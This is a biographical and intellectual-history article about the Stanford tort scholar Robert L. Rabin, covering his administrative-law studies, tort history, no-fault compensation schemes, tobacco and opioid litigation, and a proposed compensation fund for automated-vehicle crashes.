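# Robert L. Rabin: Tort Scholar, Student of No-Fault Compensation and Writer on Automated Vehicles

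## From political science to tort law, 1960 to 1980

Robert L. Rabin is an American legal scholar who studies how the law deals with accidents. He has taught at Stanford since 1970 and holds the A. Calder Mackay professorship there. Stanford Law School, in its profile *Robert L. Rabin*, calls him an expert on "torts and legislative compensation schemes", and most of his work concerns one or the other. Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever is legally responsible for the injury. A compensation scheme pays injured people out of insurance or a dedicated fund, usually whether or not anyone was careless.

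The same two interests led him to write about driverless cars. Under American law, liability for most crashes depends on whether a driver took reasonable care. If software does the driving, that question has no obvious answer, and the injured person may have to sue the manufacturer over the car's engineering. Such a lawsuit can easily cost more than the compensation for a modest injury. In 2019 Rabin and Kenneth Abraham, a law professor at the University of Virginia, proposed replacing those lawsuits with a fund paid for by manufacturers. Rabin came to the subject late, after an early career studying government agencies.

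### The law of a single injury

Suppose a worker in a furniture factory loses two fingers to a power saw. If she sues her employer in negligence, she has to prove that the employer owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty (by running the saw without a guard, say), that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered real harm. She gets nothing unless she proves all four, in which case she can recover her medical bills, all her lost earnings and a sum for pain and suffering. A nineteenth-century employer could usually still defeat the claim by showing that she had been careless herself, that she had knowingly accepted the danger, or that a fellow employee was to blame.

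Under strict liability, she must still show that the saw caused the injury and what the injury cost her, but the employer's care over the guard no longer matters. The difference is clearest in accidents where nobody did anything wrong. Abel (2020), in *Teaching Torts 1969 2008*, a memoir of the torts classroom, recalls that the casebook Rabin edited with Marc Franklin starts with a case in which a driver has an epileptic attack and injures someone. Abel thought the case an excellent way to pose the choice among no liability, liability only for fault, and liability regardless of fault. Scholars of the period also disagreed about how the law had come to prefer fault. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, challenged the traditional account, which described moral progress from an "unmoral" strict liability for directly causing harm to a moral standard of fault.

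For most workplace injuries, neither rule now decides what the worker gets from her employer. Starting in about 1911, American states replaced the lawsuit with workers' compensation, the oldest large American example of no-fault compensation. The worker has to show that her injury came from the job, or, in the words of Rabin's *The Politics of Tort Reform* (1992), that it "arose out of the workplace". She then receives medical care, a fraction of her lost wages (commonly two-thirds, up to a ceiling) and a set amount for the fingers, even if the accident was her own fault. In exchange she gives up damages for pain and suffering, the rest of her wages and, under what lawyers call the exclusive remedy rule, the right to sue her employer. If she earned $900 a week and missed ten weeks, a successful negligence suit would bring her $9,000 in lost pay, while workers' compensation at two-thirds would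 bring her $6,000. She is close to certain to receive the $6,000, but would have to prove her case to get the $9,000.

The exclusive remedy rule protects her employer, but it does not protect the company that made the saw. Against that company she can bring a products liability claim, which requires a defect of one of three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one item depart from its intended design, such as a cracked blade that slipped past inspection.
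- A design defect is a danger in every unit of the model that a safer feasible design would have reduced, and the plaintiff must usually identify that reasonable alternative design.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or cautions about a foreseeable risk.

The term "strict liability", which lawyers often use for products liability, fits only manufacturing defects well. Courts judge design and warning claims by a standard close to reasonable care, and a design claim usually needs expert engineers on both sides.

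### Northwestern, Wisconsin, Stanford

Rabin earned all his degrees at Northwestern University: a BS in 1960, a law degree in 1963 and a PhD in political science in 1967. According to the curriculum vitae on file at Stanford Law School, he joined the University of Wisconsin as an assistant professor of law in 1966, before finishing his doctorate, and became an associate professor in 1969. He went to Stanford as a visitor in 1970, took a regular post the next year, became a full professor in 1973 and has held his named chair since 1984.

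Wisconsin suited a lawyer trained in political science because its law school was a center for research on how legal institutions work in practice, rather than what appellate opinions prescribe. Lawrence Friedman, a legal historian, taught there until 1968 and then moved to Stanford. In 1967 he and the sociologist Jack Ladinsky published a study of industrial accident law, and Rabin was still referring readers to it in 1992.

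Accidents were a minor subject for Rabin at first. Only three of the sixteen articles his curriculum vitae lists before 1981 concern torts or disasters. Most of the others are about officials who decide for or against individuals, and how much anyone can do when they decide badly.

### Draft boards and welfare offices

His first article, in 1966, was about constitutional doctrine. The year before, in *United States v. Seeger*, the Supreme Court had considered the draft exemption for men who opposed war because of their religious training and belief. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Seeger*, the issue was whether a conscientious objector had to believe in a Supreme Being. The Court read the exemption to cover sincere beliefs that fill the same place in a person's life as belief in God.

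Rabin's second article, "Do You Believe in a Supreme Being: The Administration of the Conscientious Objector Exemption", appeared in the *Wisconsin Law Review* in 1967 and turned from the doctrine to how it was administered. A court could widen a definition in one opinion, but local draft boards, made up largely of unpaid volunteers, had to judge each young man's sincerity. Congress struck the reference to a Supreme Being from the statute that year. The change hardly made the boards' work easier, since, as TIME's *Draft Laws* pointed out, it raised the question of whether an atheist could now qualify. Rabin returned to the draft in 1970 with an article on how the Selective Service System processed its registrants.

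By then he had also worked on welfare, as associate counsel in Washington for the National Welfare Rights Organization in the summer of 1969. The organization's members, welfare recipients and their allies, campaigned for higher payments and fairer treatment. That same summer brought a federal deadline concerning Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which the states and the federal government funded jointly. Handler and Hollingsworth (1970), in *Reforming Welfare*, describe AFDC as concerned mainly with families without fathers and as having resisted nearly every attempt at reform.

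Congress enacted a provision in 1968 that required each state to adjust its standard of need (the amount it calculated a family required) to reflect the cost of living by July 1, 1969. States that capped their payments had to raise the caps in proportion. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1976) called this a "modest encroachment" on the states' discretion and noted that the Supreme Court had read the provision to require only one adjustment, even if prices later rose.

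The provision had a larger gap, because a state could recognize a need without paying for all of it. Suppose a state put a family's need at $200 a month and paid the whole amount. If it raised the standard to $230 and then decided to pay 87 percent of need, the family would still get about $200. The state would have complied with the rule without raising the family's benefit, though families with slightly higher incomes might now qualify for help. Rabin made the provision the subject of a case study, *Implementation of the Cost-of-Living Adjustment for AFDC Recipients* (1970). It was a good choice of case because the reform's value to a family depended so heavily on how state officials applied it.

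### Decisions without reasons

In 1972 Rabin published an empirical study of criminal referrals by federal agencies. An agency that suspects a crime in its field, such as tax fraud or the sale of adulterated food, generally cannot prosecute it. It refers the matter to the Justice Department, where a U.S. attorney (the chief federal prosecutor for a district) may take the case or decline it. Enforcement of a regulatory statute therefore depends on decisions by both the agency and the prosecutor, and courts seldom review a decision not to refer or not to prosecute. Prosecutors have to choose among cases because of the volume of complaints. *U.S. Attorneys Do Not Prosecute Many Suspected Violators of Federal Laws*, a report published later in the decade by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that prosecutors in the 94 federal districts received far more complaints than they could pursue.

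In 1975, Rabin turned to veterans' benefits with an article on the statute that kept courts from reviewing the government's decisions on claims. The benefits program also pays for injuries without proof of fault, but at the time he treated it as a problem of administrative law.

His most developed proposal from these years concerned government employees who lose their jobs. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court had held that a public job can count as property if state law entitles the employee to keep it. In *Bishop v. Wood* (1976), a city manager had fired a policeman without a hearing. The Court accepted a reading of state law under which the policeman had no such entitlement, so the Constitution gave him no procedural protection.

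In *Job Security and Due Process* (1976), Rabin traced the result to the Court's assumptions that the main thing at stake was an accurate decision and that only an evidentiary hearing could protect accuracy. Because hearings are expensive, he argued, a court that regards them as the only remedy will set a high threshold for recognizing a right, and will defer too readily to state law in doing so. He held that a dismissed employee also has an interest in a reasoned explanation, which a modest form of judicial review could secure without a hearing.

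A duty to explain is less burdensome than a hearing, so it can protect many people who would otherwise be left out. Its weakness is clear in *Bishop*, where the city manager had privately told the policeman why he was losing his job, and the policeman complained that the reasons were false. A duty to explain would have put those reasons on record for a judge to read. Whether this helped him would have depended on how far the judge was willing to examine whether they were true, and the further judges go, the closer the procedure comes to the hearing that Rabin wanted to avoid.

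By the end of the 1970s, Rabin was an established figure in administrative law. He published a book of readings, *Perspectives on the Administrative Process*, in 1979 and chaired the administrative law section of the Association of American Law Schools in 1979–80.

### A year at the Environmental Protection Agency

Rabin spent 1979–80 as a senior environmental fellow at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the spring of 1981 he published an article on one of the agency's hardest problems, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and industrial solvents. The theory was that CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that screens out harmful ultraviolet light.

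The figures in Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* show how uncertain the agency's evidence was. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone layer, plus or minus 11.5 points, and newer data suggested a figure closer to 10 percent. Each percent of ozone lost would raise the incidence of the more common, nonfatal skin cancers by about 4 percent. The chemical industry wanted to wait for measurements of depletion, but Rabin answered that emissions might have passed the tolerable level by then.

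Acting alone would not achieve much either, since the United States produced only about a third of world emissions. The EPA calculated that an immediate American cut of 70 percent, with no controls elsewhere, would reduce eventual ozone depletion only from 32 percent to 26 percent. The agency therefore proposed to freeze production at current levels and make deeper cuts when other countries did. Rabin noticed that this plan conveniently let the agency avoid saying how much ozone loss was acceptable.

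He then compared the ways of enforcing a freeze. Banning particular products, which he thought a crude tool, would require officials to decide which uses of CFCs were inessential. Design and equipment standards had more precedent. But the Rand Corporation, which had studied the economics for the EPA, found that available standards would not cover car air conditioners and building insulation, and would slow but not stop the growth of emissions. Mandatory controls would also cost industry about twice as much as a permit system that achieved the same reduction.

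Rabin preferred the permits. The agency would fix the total and issue permits measured by chlorine content, which users could trade. A foam maker with a cheap substitute could sell its permits to an electronics firm without one. The agency would not need to know either firm's costs, and if the science changed, it could adjust the number of permits it issued without revising a long list of standards. Enforcement would also be simpler, because the agency could check the sales records of the five domestic producers instead of inspecting a great many industrial users.

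No agency had yet run such a system, so the cost advantage was a projection. The EPA later used a similar system to make the American cuts under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs worldwide, but it gave the tradable allowances to producers and importers rather than users.

### The first writing on accidents

Rabin published his first article on torts, "Some Thoughts on Tort Law from a Sociopolitical Perspective", in the *Wisconsin Law Review* in 1969, in the middle of his work on the draft and welfare. His next piece on a related subject, "Dealing with Disasters: Some Thoughts on the Adequacy of the Legal System", appeared in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1978.

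Disasters are hard for a system of individual lawsuits to handle. A flood may leave thousands of victims and nobody to sue, and a company that causes a catastrophe may not have the money to pay for it. "Dealing with Disasters" is still one of the teaching areas on Rabin's curriculum vitae, and he wrote another essay on the subject in 2020. In its abstract, reprinted in Blackstone Today (2021), he observes that assistance programs pay mainly for lost property, while victims of physical harm must by default turn to tort if there is a responsible party. He finds shortcomings in both, and in the informal settlement schemes that sometimes take their place, and suggests a hybrid.

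Rabin's third early piece, *Impact Analysis and Tort Law* (1979), reviews two studies by social scientists of the effects of liability rules and suggests that such research could usefully be more ambitious. The findings of such research bear directly on a case like the factory worker's. Workers' compensation reaches more injured people, with less dispute over each claim, so much of the argument for keeping lawsuits depends on whether the threat of being sued makes employers and manufacturers more careful.

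## Historian and teacher of tort law, from 1981

Whether lawsuits make anyone more careful depends first on which accidents people can sue over. Rabin examined that issue as a historian in *The Historical Development of the Fault Principle* (1981).

### What negligence left out

Scholars who accepted the traditional story of a move from strict liability to fault disagreed about why it happened. Morton Horwitz, Lawrence Friedman and, to a lesser extent, Charles Gregory saw the change as a subsidy to young industries, which no longer had to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. Richard Posner thought fault had prevailed because it was economically efficient. Both camps assumed that by the end of the century a careless defendant generally had to pay.

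Rabin disputed that assumption. His article depends on a distinction that Keating (2012), in *Recovering Rylands*, describes as one between fault as a breach of duty and fault as a cause of action. A manufacturer may be careless and still face no claim, because the law gives the injured person no right to sue. Historians therefore have to ask what share of accidents negligence law governed to find out how far the fault principle reached. By that measure, there was largely no liability during the supposed age of universal fault liability.

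The evidence is a long series of rules that protected careless defendants. In *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842, a coachman hurt when his coach capsized could not recover from its supplier because they had no contract. The judge feared that every passenger in the next accident would sue too. For the same reason, an American who bought a defective ladder at the general store usually had no claim against its maker until a New York court changed the rule in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* in 1916. Employers had defenses against injured workers' claims. Landowners owed little to trespassers or even social guests, and governments, charities and family members had immunity. Negligence law applied most fully to accidents between strangers, such as road collisions, trains hitting people at crossings and fires started by locomotive sparks.

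Rabin's explanation concerned how judges classified disputes. Contract and property were old subjects with settled rules, whereas tort had barely become a subject. As late as the 1870s, Oliver Wendell Holmes was unsure whether it deserved to be one. Judges therefore treated an injured worker's claim as a matter of the employment contract, under which the worker had accepted the ordinary dangers of the job, including careless colleagues. If the plaintiff was a trespasser, they treated the claim as a matter of the landowner's rights. This account does not assume that judges were trying to help industry. It also weakens the efficiency theory, as Keating points out, because a manufacturer that cannot be sued has little reason to fear the cost of its own carelessness.

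Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, published a rival account the same year. He had read every nineteenth-century tort opinion of the New Hampshire and California supreme courts, and he later added South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. Schwartz found little sign of an earlier strict liability. He found instead that courts applied negligence law vigorously and held industry liable for the harm its negligence caused, except when the plaintiff was a worker or the defendant was a government.

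Rabin answered Schwartz at length in *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (2002), a memorial essay. He thought that Schwartz had mostly read the reported opinions correctly, but that they were a poor measure of the law's reach. Victims who know they have no claim do not sue, so they leave no opinions for a historian to read.

That is a fair point about method, but it makes Rabin's own thesis hard to test. He conceded that long chains of distribution were still developing in the late nineteenth century, so part of the silence about product injuries may reflect how people bought things. He countered with the common-sense argument that saws and ladders were surely no better made then than now, but he gave no count of injuries.

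The workplace cases are stronger evidence, because those plaintiffs did sue. Schwartz suggested that judges felt sympathy for seamen and empathy for railroad passengers, who were people like themselves, but little of either for railroad workers. Rabin thought the same worker would surely have fared no worse than anyone else if a train had hit him as a pedestrian, so the employment contract was the likelier reason that workers fared badly. But passengers had contracts with the railroad too, and courts protected them. Rabin replied that the common law had long imposed special duties on innkeepers and carriers. This is reasonable, but it means that one could not predict who would win from the existence of a contract alone.

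Keating accepts Rabin's main point and adds a parallel history of strict liability. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English court held a landowner liable for a reservoir that burst into a neighbor's mine, without proof that the landowner had been careless. Keating reads the case as making strict liability a general alternative to fault, on the principle that people may have to repair even harm they were justified in causing. He also thinks courts may never manage to extend it to all accidents, because it is hard to say which activity caused a harm without asking who was at fault. If a cyclist and a truck collide, for example, cycling and trucking both caused the crash.

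### Why liability grew after 1960

In 1960 many of the old limits were still in place. Over the next quarter century courts removed a lot of them, and claims multiplied. In *Tort Law in Transition*, Rabin (1988) looked at four areas of growth and asked how much of that growth the legal rules could explain.

They explained surprisingly little in medical malpractice. Surveys from 1956 and 1963 found about 1.3 claims a year for every 100 doctors, while the largest malpractice insurer reported 16.5 per 100 in 1984. The sources differ, so the comparison is rough, but Rabin saw no reason to think that doctors had become so much more careless. One estimate from California records of the 1970s was that only about one negligent injury in ten led to a claim, so claims could rise without any increase in negligence. The law still judged doctors by customary practice. Courts had stopped requiring expert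 witnesses to know the practice in the doctor's immediate locality, which made experts easier to find, but Rabin gave at least as much weight to the decline of the family doctor, because patients were more willing to sue a specialist or clinic they hardly knew.

Rabin argued that the larger change in products liability was in what people thought of as a defect. The adoption of strict liability for defective products looked like a revolution when the California Supreme Court began it in the early 1960s and most states followed, but design claims still depended on something close to reasonable care. Before the 1960s a victim might sue over the one soda bottle that exploded, but hardly anyone questioned the design of a standard product that worked as its maker intended. Courts were at first reluctant to hear claims that a car's design had made a collision more harmful than it needed to be, on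 the theory that cars were made for driving and not for crashing, but they later allowed such claims.

George Priest, a law professor at Yale, credited the new products law to the scholars Friedrich Kessler and Fleming James. Kessler wrote about the unequal bargaining power of manufacturers and consumers, and James about how insured businesses could spread losses. James's argument became known as enterprise liability, the idea that a business should bear the accident costs of its activity because it can best spread and reduce them. Rabin agreed that this idea was the dominant influence on the first decisions. But product cases did not multiply until almost a decade later, after Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety and a burst of consumer and environmental legislation. He thought those events had made people less willing to accept an injury as bad luck.

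The third area, mass litigation over drugs and toxic substances, barely existed in 1960. The cause of injury and the airline involved are clear after an airplane crash, but a cancer that appears decades after exposure may have several possible causes, and the company that made the substance may be unknown. Some claimants may also only fear falling ill. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court addressed the problem of unknown manufacturers by dividing liability for a pregnancy drug among its makers according to market share. Few cases resemble *Sindell*, though, and Rabin doubted that courts had solved the other problems.

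These lawsuits were also expensive. Researchers at the Rand Corporation calculated that victims received 52 percent of the money spent on routine car-accident litigation, but only 37 percent in cases of mass latent injury such as asbestos disease.

Rabin's fourth area was the duty of care. Courts abolished most immunities, allowed some claims for purely emotional harm and began to hold landlords, shops and therapists responsible for failing to protect people from third parties. He linked the emotional-distress cases to a new acceptance of psychotherapy, and the landlord cases to fear of urban violence.

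He rightly called these explanations speculative. The gap between the change in the rules and the rise in claims is good evidence that something besides doctrine contributed, but it cannot show whether Nader mattered more than, say, insurance. Rabin also became more cautious about how much the doctrine had changed. In 1988 he relied heavily on California decisions, among them *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), which gave all visitors to land the same claim to reasonable care. By 2002 he was warning that famous cases make change look greater than it is, and noting that about half the states still used the old categories of visitor.

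In 1988 Rabin predicted that negligence would survive, alongside some strict liability and no-fault compensation, unless a broad social welfare movement arose like the one that had produced workers' compensation.

### The casebook

Law students in the United States learn torts mainly from casebooks, which combine edited judicial opinions with notes and questions. Marc Franklin, Rabin's colleague at Stanford, started the casebook *Tort Law and Alternatives*, and Rabin was his co-author by the fourth edition, in 1987. The eleventh edition, from 2021, also lists Michael Green, Mark Geistfeld and Nora Freeman Engstrom as authors. Stanford Law School says thousands of students have used the book as their introduction to torts.

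The "alternatives" in the title are compensation schemes such as workers' compensation and no-fault car insurance. After weeks on negligence, a student can compare what a lawsuit and a scheme would each pay the same injured person.

*Seffert v. Los Angeles Transit Lines* (1961), one of the book's best-known cases, shows why the comparison matters. A bus's doors closed on a woman and the bus dragged her along the street, permanently damaging her foot. The jury awarded about $54,000 for her financial losses and $134,000 for pain and suffering. The California Supreme Court upheld the award, over a dissent by Roger Traynor, who thought the second sum excessive. A workers' compensation scheme would have paid her nothing for pain and suffering. The rules of negligence do not settle whether the $134,000 properly recognized what had happened to her or was an arbitrary figure that the transit company's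 customers would end up paying.

### Cigarettes and opioids

The limits of lawsuits were especially clear with tobacco. When Rabin published "A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation" in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1992, smokers had been suing cigarette companies for almost forty years without collecting any damages. He divided these lawsuits into two waves.

The first began in 1954, soon after research linking smoking to lung cancer became widely known. Smokers sued for negligence, deceit and breach of warranty (a seller's express or implied promise about its goods). They had difficulty showing that the companies could have known of the danger in time. In *Green v. American Tobacco Co.*, a Florida jury found that Lucky Strikes had caused a man's cancer but that the company could not have foreseen it. The state's supreme court then ruled that foresight did not matter to a warranty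 claim, but a second jury still found for the company.

The new law of strict products liability helped smokers less than they might have expected. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, had set out the rule in its 1965 Restatement, an influential summary of the law. In a comment on the rule, the institute wrote that "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful.

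A second wave of lawsuits started in 1983, when lawyers argued that the risks of cigarettes outweighed any benefit and that the companies had given inadequate warnings. By then every pack had carried a federally required warning for years, and the companies argued that smokers had made their own choice. The jury in the case of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, considered her 80 percent responsible. It still awarded her husband $400,000 for breach of an express warranty, but an appeals court set the award aside. In June 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed some of the family's claims to continue, but the family dropped the case later that year.

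Rabin also emphasized that the companies refused to settle and contested every claim through trial and appeal, whatever the cost. Lawyers for injured people usually collect a fee only if they win, so an opponent willing to spend without limit could exhaust their resources, and better legal theories did little to prevent this.

In the mid-1990s, leaked documents showed how much the tobacco companies had known about nicotine and disease, and state governments began suing them for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' favorite defense, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was weaker against states, which could also pool their resources. Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the other forty-six accepted an agreement worth about $206 billion over twenty-five years, along with restrictions on marketing. The companies raised their prices to pay for it, which discouraged smoking,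 but the agreement did not require the states to spend the money on health, and they spent most of it on other things.

By this time Rabin was involved in tobacco policy as well as its history. According to Stanford Law School, he directed a tobacco research program for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation from 1992 to 1996 and testified before a congressional committee in 1998 on the liability provisions of an earlier settlement proposal.

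He and Engstrom compared tobacco with opioids in "Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation" (2021), and wrote separately that year about no-fault compensation for the victims of both. Thousands of cities, counties and states had sued the makers and sellers of prescription painkillers, many of them for creating a public nuisance, an old claim for interference with the health or safety of the community. Governments were again the main plaintiffs, but more parties were involved in getting the product to users than with tobacco. Regulators had approved the drugs, doctors had prescribed them, and distributors and pharmacies had supplied them, so each defendant could blame someone else.

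The states did seem to have learned from the 1998 tobacco settlement to control how the money is spent. When three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion, the terms required at least 85 percent of the payments to go toward dealing with the opioid epidemic. The legal theory was less secure. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. Settlements can thus bring governments large sums quickly on a theory that courts have not accepted, but they give later plaintiffs little to rely on.

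Reporters still consult Rabin about litigation on this scale. In 2026 the technology publication The Information quoted him on a settlement by Meta, the owner of Facebook. In its headline, as Stanford Law School reproduces it, the publication warned of a "wider legal war".

### Judging tort law by its results

In all this work Rabin treated tort law as one institution among several and asked who claims, who gives up, what the process costs and whether an agency could do better. His approach owes much to the law and society movement's research on law in practice, which he had known at Wisconsin. His essay on Schwartz cites a classic example of that research, H. Laurence Ross's 1970 study of insurance adjusters. Negligence law called for an inquiry into each driver's care, but the adjusters settled claims by asking who had broken a traffic rule and applying rough formulas for damages.

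Rabin advised the American Law Institute on its third Restatement, first on products liability (1992–97) and then on the general principles of torts (1997–2012). The torts section of the Association of American Law Schools gave him its William Prosser Award in 2008. In 2011 DePaul University devoted its annual torts symposium to his scholarship, and the DePaul Law Review published the papers in its Winter 2012 issue (volume 61, issue 2). The contributors included Kenneth Abraham, his later co-author on driverless cars, and Engstrom, who wrote on the decline of no-fault car insurance. In his own paper, *Reflections on Tort and the Administrative State* (2012), Rabin returned to the relation between courts and government agencies, a subject that connects his early and later work.

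In the same issue, Goldberg and Zipursky (2012) challenged his method. In *Convergence and Contrast in Tort Scholarship*, they found three oppositions running through his work: individual against bureaucratic compensation, fault against enterprise liability, and legal realism (which looks to what courts and other officials do) against formalism (which takes legal concepts at face value). John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, the leading proponents of civil recourse theory, hold that tort law exists to let a person who has suffered a legal wrong obtain redress from whoever committed it. In their view, compensation and deterrence may follow from a tort suit but do not define it.

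Goldberg and Zipursky used *Seffert* as their test case. They thought it showed both the power and the limits of the law and society approach, and that their own theory could better explain what is at stake in limits on damages for pain and suffering. Someone studying institutions sees the $134,000 as a payment whose size is hard to predict and whose cost other people will share, so a cap may look sensible. But if the award is redress for a wrong, a cap takes away something the victim had a right to, and savings elsewhere do not obviously justify that.

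The objection is strong where someone has behaved badly, as the tobacco companies had. It is weaker for ordinary accidents, in which an insurer usually pays and an adjuster may settle the claim without anyone deciding who wronged whom. Civil recourse theory can identify what the victim is entitled to demand, but not how many victims get it or at what cost. Rabin's studies of malpractice and tobacco show how few people may collect compensation even when their legal right to it looks secure.

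## No-fault compensation and enterprise responsibility, 1985 to 2021

In 1985 Rabin began drafting proposals to change the tort system, while continuing to study it, as reporter for the American Bar Association's Action Commission to Improve the Tort Liability System. Liability insurance premiums were rising steeply, some doctors and businesses could not get coverage, and state legislatures were responding with caps on damages. The commission opposed caps on damages for pain and suffering and preferred that judges correct excessive awards case by case. McKay (1987) presented the commission's work in *Rethinking the Tort Liability System*.

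The American Law Institute commissioned a study of personal injury law in 1986, with Paul Weiler of Harvard as chief reporter. Rabin joined in 1988 as an associate reporter, a position Kenneth Abraham also held. The two-volume study, *Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury*, appeared in 1991.

### What the 1991 study proposed

The reporters did not think Americans sued too often. Replying to critics, Abraham, Rabin and Weiler (1993) cited a Harvard team's research on New York hospitals. About one patient in a hundred was injured through negligence, but only one in 7.5 of those victims filed a claim, and one in fifteen collected anything. In a 1991 Rand survey, one in a hundred people who reported a serious injury from a consumer product collected money through a lawsuit. Most such injuries involve no defect, so the hospital figures are better evidence of a shortfall in claims.

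The reporters complained that the system paid erratically. Malpractice awards were about three times as large as awards in car cases for victims of the same age with equally severe injuries, and the most severely injured people usually recovered only part of their financial losses. A cap on damages would take the most from those people, so the reporters opposed caps and proposed different rules.

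Suppose a surgeon's negligence costs a patient $90,000 in medical bills and lost pay, of which her own insurance covers $60,000. Under the traditional rule, she can claim the full $90,000. Under the study's proposals, she could have claimed only the uninsured $30,000, and her insurers could not have reclaimed their money from her award. For pain and suffering, the jury would have used a scale that gave the largest sums to young people with severe injuries. The defendant would also have paid her lawyer's fee, which plaintiffs normally pay out of their damages.

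That defendant would have been the hospital, even if the surgeon was not its employee. The reporters thought a hospital was better placed than an individual doctor to notice a pattern of mistakes and change its procedures. They also wanted some hospitals to try no-fault compensation. A participating hospital would pay any patient whose treatment disabled them for, say, two months or more, whether or not anyone had been negligent. It would cover medical costs that other insurance did not and perhaps 80 percent of lost wages, up to twice the state average. Patients who preferred to keep their right to sue could go elsewhere. The reporters recommended a pilot because nobody knew what such a plan would cost, or how reliably it could separate the effects of treatment from those of the original illness.

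Their most radical proposal concerned diseases caused by pollution. A plaintiff ordinarily has to show that a chemical more probably than not caused her illness. If a chemical causes 30 of every 100 cases of a cancer in an exposed town, no victim can meet that standard, and the company pays nothing. If it causes 60, all 100 victims can, and the company pays for 40 cancers it did not cause. Under the proposal, each victim would have received 30 percent of her damages in the first town and 60 percent in the second. The rule would have applied to probabilities between 20 and 80 percent, if the statistical evidence had wide scientific support.

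In principle, the rule makes a company pay for exactly the harm it does. It would also have exposed chemical manufacturers to many claims that they could defeat at the time, and defense lawyers in the institute fought it as hard as plaintiffs' lawyers fought the changes to damages. The institute's leadership ended the project without putting the recommendations to its members. According to the abstract of *The American Law Institute's Reporters' Study on Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury* (1993), a reprint of the study's introduction, the council "endorsed the value of the Study", but the reporters themselves said it had decided to "duck" the fundamental policy questions.

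Academic critics were just as divided. Jeffrey O'Connell, a co-inventor of the best-known American plan for no-fault car insurance, thought the reporters should have replaced the system instead of adjusting it. In *A Lost Opportunity*, O'Connell and Oldfather (1993) found the study comprehensive but lacking in vision and urgency. Phillips (1993), in *Comments on the Reporters' Study of Enterprise Responsibility for Personal Injury*, disagreed, arguing that tort law and jury trials worked well and that moving malpractice liability from doctors to hospitals was impractical. Abraham and his colleagues answered O'Connell that abolishing tort law was politically impossible, but feasibility was a weak argument for their more moderate package because it failed too.

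### Why a business should pay

The study's title echoed the idea of enterprise liability, which Rabin (1996) examined in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*. Following George Priest, he distinguished the two reasons for it: spreading the cost of accidents and preventing them.

For example, suppose a company sells 100,000 power tools, and ten of them cause injuries that cost $100,000 each. Ten families face a heavy loss if the company does not have to pay. If it must pay, it can recover the $1 million by charging $10 more per tool. It also has a good reason to add a $5 guard that would prevent the injuries.

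Rabin argued that this way of thinking had changed the law well beyond products liability. In 1973, eighteen boxcars of bombs exploded in a California rail yard. The railroad argued that it should not be strictly liable because it had been obliged to accept the government's cargo. A federal court rejected this argument because the railroad could pass the loss on to the public either way. In a strict liability case from 1928, by contrast, California's highest court had relied on the principle that people must not use their own rights in ways that infringe the rights of others. Rabin called the change a move from corrective justice, which concerns what one person owes another, to collective justice, which concerns what arrangement is best for society.

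He saw the same influence in negligence cases. Courts had held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have to warn the intended victim, but no court had imposed that duty on a bartender or dentist who heard the same threat. Rabin thought this was because treating disturbed people is the therapist's business, so dealing with the risk of violence is part of the job.

He also had two doubts about how far the idea could go, one of them about fairness. In 1982 New Jersey's supreme court held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers nobody could have known about when the companies sold the product. The ruling made sense as enterprise liability, because the companies could still spread the cost better than their victims. But most lawyers thought it unjust, and within two years the court had confined the rule to asbestos.

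The other doubt was that the two reasons can conflict. A knife manufacturer can spread the cost of kitchen accidents better than the cook who cuts a finger, but the cook can more easily avoid the cut. Courts do not make knife manufacturers pay for such accidents, and juries had mostly refused to make cigarette companies pay smokers. By 1996, legislatures were cutting back damages, and Rabin thought enterprise liability was "perhaps in a state of eclipse".

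A compensation scheme avoids some of the unfairness, because a company can contribute to a fund without a court finding that it did wrong. Spreading losses still conflicts with preventing them. No-fault schemes generally pay careless victims as well as careful ones, on the view that compensating victims matters more than discouraging their carelessness.

### Four schemes and their terms

Rabin wrote the study's chapter on administrative compensation schemes and later published a version of it as *Some Thoughts on the Efficacy of a Mass Toxics Administrative Compensation Scheme* (Rabin, 1993). In it, he explained that the designers of any scheme must decide which injuries qualify, what to pay for them, who will pay, and whether to bar lawsuits or allow some to continue. American schemes differ on each of these points.

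| Scheme | Injuries that qualify | Benefits | Who pays | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Those that arise from work | Medical care and part of lost wages | Employers, at rates that partly reflect risk | None against the employer, but other companies remain open to suit |
| Auto no-fault | Those that arise from the use of a vehicle | Medical costs and lost wages, up to a limit | Vehicle owners, through their own insurance | Allowed above a cost or severity threshold |
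| Childhood vaccine program | Listed reactions within a listed time after a listed vaccine | Medical care, average lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax on each dose | Allowed if the claimant first goes through the program and rejects its award |
| September 11th fund | Death or physical injury in the attacks | Individually calculated losses, less insurance and similar payments | Federal taxpayers | Claimants give up the right to sue |

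These terms affect one another. For example, if seriously injured people can still sue, a scheme can offer lower benefits, but it will save less on legal fees.

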